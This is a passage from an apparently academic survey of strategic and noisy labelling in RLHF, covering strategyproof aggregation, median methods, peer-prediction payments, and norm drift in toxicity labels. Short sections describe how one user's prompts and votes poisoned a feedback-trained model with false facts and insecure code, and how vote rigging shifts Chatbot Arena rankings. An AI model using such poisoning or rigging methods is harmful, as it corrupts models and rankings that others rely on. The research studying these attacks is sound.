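Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always choose the output they prefer, with no randomness, and if the training questions match those the system will face. This seems at first to contradict the Borda result, but the difference comes from how they model the trained system. It receives two options and chooses between them with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so on average it acts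 as if it drew an annotator at random for each question and copied that person's choice. An annotator who falsely reports preferring C to A therefore makes the system choose C over A more often and gets nothing in return.

The tactic works when the developer uses the scores to search for the best output, because then C rarely appears and the false labels only lower A's score. Whether misreporting benefits the annotator therefore depends partly on how strongly the developer optimises for high scores, and in RLHF developers usually do so quite strongly.

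Even in the model used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, annotators can gain by exaggerating if honest labels are noisy. Someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time does better by choosing it every time. This is barely a lie, since annotators are ordinarily told to mark the reply they lean towards. But always choosing A makes the preference look stronger than it is, and the effect is proportional to that person's share of the labels.

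### Why strategyproof rules can be costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues study strategyproof methods of combining labels, which remove annotators' incentive to lie. They prove that in the worst case, with k annotators, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof treats the training method as an election and then applies a voting theorem from the 1970s.

Any election with k voters can be treated as a training problem with k annotators. Each candidate becomes an output with its own feature, so annotators can assign any value to any output. Suppose each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. The training method uses these preferences to pick one output, so it is also a voting rule. If no annotator can gain by misreporting to it, no voter can gain by lying in the election.

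By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that involves no chance, can elect at least three different candidates and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite. A strategyproof training method that involves no chance must therefore always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two outputs.

Both methods can choose an output with very low total value. With 100 annotators, the dictator's favourite may be worthless to the other 99, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total value is then 1, when it could have been almost 100. A method restricted to two outputs fails when everyone finds both nearly worthless.

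Adding chance to the rule does not help in the worst case. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules restricted to two candidates. Suppose each of the 100 annotators has a favourite that nobody else values, and all of them share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing a random annotator's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while choosing the shared second choice gives 99. A rule that reliably finds the shared second choice would have to respond to what annotators say about their second choices, and in some elections that gives an annotator a reason to lie about theirs. More data would not help, because the limit applies even when the developer knows every report perfectly.

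The bound describes the worst case, and real annotators agree more than the annotators in that case do. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare a strategyproof method loses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The method gives each annotator an equal chance of deciding each question. They prove that a single trained model can reproduce or closely approach its average effect. The method's worst case is also very bad, but on these four datasets it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

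Both this method and ordinary RLHF left some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data worse off than a system that chose at random would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the recorded choices as honest, so their results indicate what would be lost by preventing misreporting, but not how common misreporting is.

### Limiting exaggeration with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up exact strategyproofness and makes extra assumptions in return for better results. It relies on a median being much harder to move by exaggeration than an average. Suppose five annotators want the weight on caution to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average is 0.46 and the median is 0.4. If the last annotator reports 5 instead of 0.9, the average jumps to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. That annotator could move the median only by reporting below 0.4, which would push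 it further from the 0.9 they want.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that people can manipulate an average but not a median. The median result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person prefers results closer to their own ideal. The economist Hervé Moulin described the strategyproof rules for such preferences in 1980. However, *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that real voters' preferences may not be single-peaked. The annotator who wants 0.9 might think that a weak warning is worse than almost no warning. They would then prefer 0.3 to 0.4, and could get 0.3 by reporting 0.

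The method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, using only that person's labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the annotator gives more labels.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination to get the full set of possible medians.
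4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step is the pessimistic one, and it stops the method from choosing a system that looks good only because there is little data about it.

With many features, a median is not enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the possible systems form a rectangle, meaning the developer can set the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best system then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. Someone who likes caution can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like it even more, because their report was already positive. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, annotators would do best to report honestly.

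Without the rectangle, the median can fail. Suppose the only possible outputs are A (1/2, 1/2) and B (3/4, 0), and three annotators have weights (0, −0.5), (0.5, 0.6) and (2, 0.6) on confidence and caution. The medians are 0.5 and 0.6, so A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.375. The first annotator dislikes warnings, does not care about confidence and prefers B. By claiming a weight of 5 on confidence, they raise the median confidence weight to 2. A now scores 1.3 and B scores 1.5, so the method chooses B. The lie works because the more confident reply is also the one with no warning. Many features of real replies are linked in this way. For example, a reply can't easily be both complete and very short.

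Even with the rectangle, the developer has only estimates of the weights, and errors in these estimates can create small incentives to misreport. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is limited to

```
gain from misreporting ≤ C × κ × √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )
```

Here n is the number of labels from each annotator, C is a constant and κ measures how poorly that annotator's comparisons cover the possible systems. The comparisons must cover every possible system, not just the best one, because a misreport could push training towards a system that nobody would otherwise consider.

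The main term in this bound is √(d/n), which is 0.1 with 10 features and 1,000 labels per annotator. But a language model represents a text with thousands of numbers. With 4,000 features and the same 1,000 labels, the term is 2, and a bound of 2 is uninformative if outputs have values between 0 and 1. A user who clicks on a few replies a year provides far too few labels for a useful guarantee.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far the chosen system can fall short of the best average value. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the limit is √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators and n is the number of labels each annotator provides. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. With 10 features and 100 annotators, the first term is about 0.32, and each annotator would have to provide a million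 labels for the second term to be as small. The method may do better in practice than this worst-case limit, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. It does if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than the rest. The median limits the influence of strong preferences, whether they are exaggerated or real. Suppose that 20% of users put a weight of 1 on information about the Pell Grant and 80% put −0.1 on it. The average is 0.12, so including the information would be best overall. But the median is −0.1 however many users take part, so the method would leave it out.

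Finally, the method assumes that each annotator's weights stay the same throughout, so it handles changing standards no better than any other stationary method.

### How much one annotator can change

These results are most relevant if annotators know enough to manipulate the outcome and have enough influence to make it worthwhile. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels. Contractors rarely understand this. They do not know what the other annotators chose, which labels the developer will discard or which outputs are nearly tied, so they would struggle to plan something like the false labels for C. But they can mark whichever reply favours their side without knowing any of this, and doing so will usually push a pooled reward model in the direction they want.

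One contractor in a large project has little influence. Suppose 1,000 annotators give equally many labels on a topic and are evenly split between two kinds of reply. If one of them switches from always choosing one kind to always choosing the other, the share changes by 0.1 percentage points and the score gap by 0.004. With β at 0.1, the odds in the trained system change by about 4%. But thirty annotators who coordinate can shift the share by 3 percentage points, which multiplies the odds by 3.3, as in the example of annotators under strain.

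An annotator has much more influence on topics that few others label. If only five people label prompts about a local land dispute, each provides 20% of the labels on average. The total size of the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could steer the model on a particular topic. An auditor would find it more useful to know the largest share of labels on each sensitive topic that came from a single person or vendor.

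Users who give feedback through a product may have more influence than contractors, because they can choose their own prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed in experiments that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, could change how a model trained on that feedback behaved for everyone. The changes included new false facts, less secure code and invented financial news. The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out on a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter votes or mix them with much other data.

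### Evidence from public votes

Public leaderboards are a useful comparison because their rules are known and a lot of money depends on the results. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Companies advertise their positions in the ranking, and developers use the platform when they design new models.

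Several groups have tested how many votes it would take to change Chatbot Arena's ranking, using copies of past votes to avoid disturbing the real site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that adding hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million could improve a model's position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes would be enough to change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. In one simulation, a model near the bottom needed 126 votes to rise by one place and 1,246 to rise by 50.

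These simulations show how vulnerable a site would be without strong defences. Min and colleagues told the platform about the problem in September 2024. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* described the problem as fixable and reported working with the platform on countermeasures. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied the problem again using public LMArena data and explicitly connected it to the Borda count. It found that voters could raise a favoured model's ranking by changing their votes on its competitors, much as the three annotators did with reply C, and proposed defences.

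A ranking can also be fragile when nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top-ranked model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In both, the second-placed model had unexpectedly lost to a much weaker one. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were practically tied, so the Chatbot Arena result undermines a claim to first place much more than a claim to be among the best.

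Careless voters can have similar effects. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimated that if 10% of votes were careless, two of the three models it examined could move five places. It also concluded that nobody can tell what the real share is, because a careless vote looks the same as an honest vote between two replies of similar quality. An unexpected change in a ranking is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

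### Evidence from paid labelling

There is very little public evidence of paid annotators deliberately steering models. The contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose is one anonymous case. The theoretical papers prove that an incentive to misreport exists under their assumptions, and the leaderboard studies simulate what attackers could do, but neither measures how often contractors misreport to change a model.

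Many suspicious labels have innocent explanations, such as the non-attitudes and constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. A developer that treated every inconsistency as manipulation would accuse many honest annotators. It could also miss real manipulators, because someone who always favours the same side is consistent and will pass a test that repeats earlier comparisons.

The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a successful misreport looks like a sincere minority opinion. Most contractors probably have little reason to misreport, since each has little influence and could lose their job. Misreporting is a greater risk where a few people label a politically sensitive topic, where a vendor or an organised group controls many accounts, or where anyone can vote. In those cases, a developer that tells a regulator its labels reflect what people want should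 be able to explain what would have stopped a small group from changing the result.

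## Paying annotators for honest labels

A developer cannot see whether a label matches the annotator's own judgment, but it can pay more for labels that probably do. It can judge this by comparing labels with an answer key or with other annotators' labels. Both methods assume that annotators care only about pay and effort, so someone with strong views about how a chatbot describes a war may label dishonestly despite a bonus of a few dollars. To deal with annotators who want to steer the model, the developer can also charge them for the effect their labels have on everyone else.

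Economists usually ask whether honesty is an equilibrium under such a rule, meaning that each annotator does best by being honest if the others are honest too. This condition is weaker than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others do.

### Bonuses for known answers

The simplest payment rule is to hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. The annotator receives a base payment for the batch and a bonus for getting enough golden questions right. Someone who picks at random between two answers has a 25% chance of getting two out of two golden questions right and about a 0.1% chance of getting ten out of ten. Working carefully is worthwhile for the annotator if the higher chance of a bonus justifies the extra effort.

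Golden questions are hard to find because many comparisons of chatbot replies have no correct answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question needs an answer that nearly everyone would give and must look like the ordinary items. They suggest using the comparisons for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. In most of the six public datasets they examined, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time.

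They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to pick a particular reply.

| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven items, if both golden answers were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong |
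|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful annotators from careless ones slightly better, but the gap between the two groups was only about 4 percentage points larger, or less than a third of one question per person. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made people more careful.

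A developer can use an expert's label as the known answer instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If a careful annotator prefers A with probability p and the expert does with probability q, then

```
chance of agreeing with the expert = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)
```

When p and q are both 90%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. When both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees 52% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On three of four public datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. They point out that a company able to pay experts to check that many labels could have the experts do the labelling instead.

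Their alternative is to pay for consistency on repeated comparisons, which needs no answer key and does not penalise unusual tastes. The chance that the two labels match is

```
chance of a match = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2
```

where δ is the share of items on which even a careful annotator ends up guessing. Such a bonus also rewards anyone who always picks the longer reply.

Annotators also adjust their effort to the accuracy of the check. If their effort were fixed, extra checks would quickly make a careful annotator very unlikely to miss the bonus through bad luck. But an annotator who knows the check is accurate can reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark, where bad luck can still make them miss the bonus.

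Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much the company loses compared with what it would get if it could observe effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus, and like 1/n if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Ignoring constants, going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces the loss about 14-fold with the bonus and 100-fold with graduated pay. The proofs assume that annotators dislike risk and that the company knows enough about their costs to predict how they will respond.

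### When the answer key is out of date

An answer key records which reply counted as better when the key was written. If standards change and the key is not updated, scoring labels against it penalises the annotators whose standards changed first.

In a hypothetical test, annotators must answer at least nine of ten golden questions correctly to earn the bonus. On two of the questions, the key favours a reply containing a term that some people have recently come to find disrespectful. All the annotators are careful and follow their own standards 95% of the time. Those who still hold the old standard pass 91% of the time, while those who have adopted the new one pass 7%.

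The second group can win back the bonus by giving the answers in the key. Since they don't know which questions are golden, they have to apply the old standard to the ordinary items as well. If 20% of the annotators had adopted the new standard and the developer instead dismisses everyone who fails, only about 2% of those who remain will be annotators who had adopted it. In both cases, the labels will contain little sign that anything has changed.

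Choosing golden questions with a reward model adds to this risk, because the model was trained on older labels and its confidence will be highest where earlier annotators agreed. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the selected questions, which would help if the experts had noticed the change.

Repeated questions avoid the fixed key but assume that the annotator's view stays the same. A fully careful annotator with δ = 0.1 should give matching labels 95% of the time. If their view has reversed on a fifth of the repeated items, the rate falls to 77%. The formula then implies that they judged only 60% of the items carefully, so a developer could dismiss them for changing their mind.

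Neither check works well on users who label replies in a product, because the company does not choose their prompts and cannot make them answer twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user replies from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, then a user who does so only half the time is probably clicking at random. The company can discard that user's labels, but this gives users no reason to be more careful. A user who has come to dislike the stronger model's style may also look inattentive.

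### Paying for agreement with other annotators

Peer prediction does away with the answer key. It pays annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's reports.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their system treats each report as a forecast of another person's report and pays for the forecast using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by stating their true probabilities.

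For example, if replies A and B are equally likely to be better and each annotator identifies the better one 80% of the time, an annotator who judges A better should expect a 68% chance that a peer chooses A. The system treats a report of "A" as a 68% forecast that the peer will choose A, and a report of "B" as a 32% forecast. One suitable score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If the peer is honest, an annotator who judges A better expects a score of 0.78 for reporting A and 0.65 for reporting B.

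Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. If everyone always says A, each annotator earns 0.90, more than honest annotators earn. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, describes the general problem that equilibria with uninformative reports can pay at least as well as honesty. The system also needs the 68% and 32% in advance, so if a change in standards alters how often annotators agree, the scores will be based on outdated probabilities.

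Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and also for a prediction of how common each answer will be. The score for an answer is

```
log( actual share giving the answer / average predicted share )
```

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions. If 30% choose B when the average prediction was 20%, those who chose B score 0.41 and those who chose A score −0.13. Honesty pays because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who prefers B will usually expect B to be more common than others predict, even if they know they are in a minority.

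This could favour early adopters of a new standard if others underestimate how far it has spread. If others overestimate it, early adopters lose out. For example, they score −0.29 when annotators predict 40% and the actual share is still 30%. The method is also slower than ordinary labelling because annotators have to answer two questions per item.

Another approach, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, uses several items to avoid both the extra question and the table of probabilities. Two annotators label the same items, and each earns

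```
pay = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items
```

In a hypothetical example, A and B are each the better reply on half the items, and two annotators judge independently, each with 80% accuracy. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One annotator's answer to one item matches the other's answer to a different item with probability 0.50. Their average pay is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Someone who always answers A earns 0 on average, because they agree with the other annotator just as often across different items as on the same one.

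"Right" here means the answer that careful annotators tend to share. On a pure matter of taste, where two honest people agree only by chance, both earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so the rule gives them no reason to read the replies.

### Peer prediction for comparisons

Comparisons of replies are linked, so they are not interchangeable. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this pattern. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first annotator chooses A, they gain a point if the second chooses C over B and lose one if the second chooses B. They also gain a point if the third chooses A over C and lose one if the third chooses C.

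A person who prefers A has some evidence that others will also find A good and B bad, so they can expect to gain by reporting their preference honestly. If the true scores under the Bradley-Terry model are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, each of the other labels supports A with probability 62%. Choosing A then earns 0.49 points on average, while choosing B loses 0.49. If everyone answers at random, they earn 0 on average. If everyone reverses their answers, they earn as much as honest annotators, though this would take some coordination.

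The argument requires annotators to be similar enough that one person's preference is evidence about another's. Chen, Feng and Yu note that this may not hold for political opinions, or for phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and stable. If two people from the second group determine the pay of someone from the first, that person may earn more by misreporting.

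To test the rule, they applied it to old rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 women aged 30 to 49, who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan. They chose this fairly uniform group so that the data would fit the assumptions better. More than 75% of the women would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Even in this group, up to a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money with their real answers.

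A rule that rewards honesty on average may stop doing so when a company converts scores into an all-or-nothing bonus. An annotator far below the pass mark might prefer erratic answers, which score worse on average but occasionally very well. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a stronger standard, which requires an honest annotator to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. It reports that no existing peer-prediction rule met this standard without strong assumptions.

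*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple rule can meet it when annotators rank several replies. The rule pays for each pair of replies that two annotators put in the same order. If one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on the order of B and C.

The proof assumes that an annotator's honest comparison is always more likely to agree with a peer's than to disagree, whatever else the annotator knows. But an annotator who prefers the shorter of two replies may know that 70% of their peers prefer the longer one. If the rule pays one point for agreement, that annotator expects 0.3 points for an honest label and 0.7 for a misreport. An early adopter of a new standard is in the same position until enough peers adopt it too.

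### When annotators copy the same AI tool

Peer prediction also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Contractors use AI tools even where companies forbid it, and two people who copy the same tool will share its errors. In the earlier calculation, they would agree on every item. If the tool chooses A and B equally often, they would agree across different items half the time, so each would earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Copying therefore pays almost three times as much as judging the items themselves, even if the tool is often wrong.

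If only one annotator copies, they do not necessarily gain. The table assumes that the tool is right 70% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to people's errors.

| | Pay if the peer judges | Pay if the peer copies the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator judges | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Annotator copies the tool | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Honest labeling and copying the tool are both equilibria here. With these numbers, copying pays more on average once about 14% of the other annotators copy, even before counting the time it saves. If the tool is right 90% of the time, even the first annotator to copy it gains, because the tool predicts an honest peer's label better than the annotator's own judgment does.

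Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer runs an AI tool on the items, then subtracts the annotators' rate of agreement across different items, using only items that received the same answer from the tool. Two people who copy that tool now agree just as often across these items as on the same item, so they earn 0. In the example with a tool that is right 70% of the time, honest annotators still earn 0.15. If the tool is right 90% of the time, they earn only 0.06, because annotators are paid only for information that the tool does not already provide.

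The correction works less well if the developer and the annotators use different tools. Zhang, Pang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, label real datasets of toxic comments and chatbot replies. When the developer's model differed from the copier's, the copier's labels often remained clearly correlated with human annotators' labels after the correction. Some correlation remained even between two separate runs of the same model. An annotator who reads the items and then blends their own judgment with the tool's answer can also defeat the rule in some cases.

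To test detection, they replaced some of the annotators in these datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. On the 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, the corrected rule scored a genuine annotator above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the uncorrected rule. These models are now old, and a newer one may predict human choices better, which would leave less for the rule to reward.

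There is little evidence about how real annotators respond to any of these rules. The sushi rankings and the datasets used by Zhang, Pang and colleagues contain answers that people gave before the researchers applied the payment rules, so nobody chose an answer with the rule in mind. Earlier researchers paid people under peer-prediction rules, but for other kinds of task. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues paid people to compare chatbot replies, but it tested answer keys, and each person labelled only nine pairs.

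### When standards change during a batch

The usual theory of peer prediction over many items is stationary. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which each pair of answers is an independent draw from one joint distribution and annotators use the same strategy on every item.

A change over time can make worthless labels look informative. Suppose two annotators never read the replies. In the first month, each independently picks the longer reply 80% of the time. In the second month, after hearing that reviewers now want shorter replies, each independently picks the longer one 20% of the time. In both months, they agree on the same item with probability 0.68. Over the two months, each picks the longer reply half the time, so they agree across different items with probability 0.50. They earn the difference, 0.18, which is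 as much as the two honest annotators who were right 80% of the time.

If the developer compared only items from the same month, these two would earn 0. To do this, the developer would need to know roughly when the change happened or use short batches. Aznag and colleagues prove that short batches are possible in principle. When annotators choose between two answers, a rule can reward honesty with as few as four shared items, without assuming anything about how the annotators' answers are related. With three or fewer, no rule of this kind works if the number of items is fixed in advance. But pay based on four items would depend heavily on luck, so annotators would have to trust that it evens out over many batches.

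Shorter batches do not protect someone whose standards change before their peers' do. If an annotator in the original example reverses their view on a fifth of the items and the peer does not, the annotator's average pay falls from 0.18 to about 0.11. The annotator could recover the difference by continuing to report their old view.

### Charging people for their effect on others

Auction theory offers a way to deal with people who care about the trained system itself. Each participant states how much every possible system is worth to them in money. The developer chooses the system with the highest total stated value, and charges each participant for the loss that their participation causes the others:

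```
charge = best total value for the others without this participant
         − total value for the others under the chosen system
```

This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. In the earlier example, annotator 1 wants confident replies and annotator 2 wants cautious ones. In money terms, output A is worth 1/2 to each of them, while output B is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. If both report honestly, the developer chooses A. Annotator 1 gains 1/2 and pays nothing, because the developer would have chosen A for annotator 2 alone.

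If annotator 1 lied as before to get B, annotator 2 would lose the 1/2 that A is worth to them, so annotator 1 would have to pay 1/2. Annotator 1's net gain would be 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than they get by being honest.

The same reasoning applies to any number of participants. Each person's net gain is their own value for the chosen system plus the others' stated values for it, minus an amount that their own report cannot change. They therefore want the developer to choose the system for which the sum of these values is highest, and reporting honestly leads the developer to choose it. This holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof. Because the rule charges people money, it avoids the limits that apply to strategyproof voting rules.

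Annotators would find the rule odd because honest participants can owe money. In the example, annotator 2 owes 1/4, since annotator 1 would have received B if annotator 2 had not taken part. A developer could give everyone a fixed fee to cover such charges. The developer would also need to ask annotators how much money each option is worth to them, which a choice between A and B does not reveal, and wealthier people might honestly state higher amounts for the same concern.

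The rule is also vulnerable to collusion. If two participants each claim that B is worth 10 to them, B may win by so much that neither claim changes the result on its own, and then neither participant pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

Researchers have adapted auction-style payments to language models, though not mainly for hired annotators. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes two examples from 2024, in which Sun and colleagues designed payments for fine-tuning a model with several parties' reward models, and Soumalias and colleagues designed them for online advertising. Hao and Duan object that such methods mostly collect preferences only once. If participants' values change afterwards, neither the chosen system nor the charges will reflect this. But participants who expect to be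 asked again may misreport now to gain influence later.

Instead of paying people, Hao and Duan's own method gives more weight to those whose past reports turned out to be accurate. They prove that this keeps reports honest over repeated rounds. Their examples are questions such as whether a road is congested, which traffic sensors can settle later, but a developer has no comparable way to check which of two replies is more tactful.

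## How changing social norms alter what a label means

Suppose annotators marked 20% of a chatbot's replies as harmful in 2022 and 25% in 2026. The developer couldn't tell from these figures alone whether people had become stricter, because different prompts or different annotators could produce the same rise. In each row of this table, the share marked harmful rises from 20% to 25%.

| What changed | 2022 | 2026 |
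|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Half are about medicines (annotators mark 30% of replies) and half are small talk (they mark 10%) | Three-quarters are about medicines |
| The annotators | Half are strict (they mark 30%) and half are lenient (they mark 10%) | Three-quarters are strict |
| Their judgments | Everyone marks 20% of replies | The same people mark 25% of the same replies |

If only the prompts or the annotators have changed, each person would still judge the same reply the same way. The old labels are as accurate as before, and the developer can make the two years comparable by giving each topic or group the same weight in both. But if people's judgments have changed, an old label no longer records what its annotator thinks. Only this kind of change alters what a label means, and weighting by topic or group cannot correct for it.

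A change of annotators can still matter a great deal, because it alters whose views the trained system reflects. In one round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the newcomer raised the average from 27% to about 40%, which could be mistaken for a sharp rise in stigma.

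Prompts change with the news. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), which covers five datasets in four languages, points out that abusive content follows popular topics and current events. A classifier trained before a pandemic may do badly during it simply because the topics of abuse have changed.

### Why "harmful", "offensive" and "respectful" are exposed

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes standards that hold whatever people believe from standards that a community's beliefs create. The maximum daily dose of a medicine is a standard of the first kind. A label that marks a chatbot's stated dose as correct may be mistaken, but a change in social norms cannot make it mistaken. Whether a reply is offensive, however, depends on what some community finds offensive, so the right label can change when the community does.

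The label "harmful" applies to a dangerous dose as a matter of fact, but people disagree about whether it applies to a stereotype, and their views change. Whether a response is "respectful" often depends on single words. For example, "wheelchair-bound" was once an ordinary phrase, but many style guides now recommend "wheelchair user."

A written definition helps only if its own terms are stable. For *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in eight world regions rated how offensive various texts were. Half used their own idea of offensiveness, and half received a definition of extremely offensive language that included "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language". Anyone applying that definition still has to decide what counts as rude, which also depends on social norms.

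A developer cannot always settle how a text should be labelled by asking the people concerned. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined how members of the same community judge texts containing slurs that some of them have reclaimed, using the words about themselves with affection or pride. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about whether a use was reclaimed ranged from −0.025 to 0.211 for three slurs. With so little agreement, small samples of community members drawn in two successive years could give quite different results even if nobody had changed their mind.

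Side-by-side comparisons are less affected by a general rise in strictness, but they do not help when a norm affects only one of the two replies. If reply A says "wheelchair-bound" and reply B says "wheelchair user", a new norm against "wheelchair-bound" shifts annotators' preferences toward reply B.

### Scoring old text again

The cleanest test would be to ask similar people the same question about the same posts several years apart. Researchers have rarely done this with toxicity data. More often, they have scored old text with a newer classifier or tested a classifier on posts from different years.

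*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts from a dataset that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. The published scores came from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and dated from before September 2020. By those scores, 21,744 of the prompts were toxic. In February 2023, Perspective API rated only 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic, a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

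The text was identical and nearly all the changes went in one direction, so neither new prompts nor random error explains the fall. But nobody had asked people to judge the prompts again. The company behind Perspective retrains it to correct weaknesses and biases, and an improved classifier might flag fewer harmless sentences that contain a word that often appears in toxic text. The result is therefore poor evidence that people had become more tolerant.

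It is better evidence that toxicity scores from different years are not comparable. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on a public benchmark less than six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking from least to most toxic.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average result, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. This score is

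```
F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)
```

where a hit is a hateful post that the model correctly flags. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations of words. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham but has become a political insult. They also say that shifts in topic, in the meaning of words and in what people find offensive are hard to separate, and they do not try to separate them.

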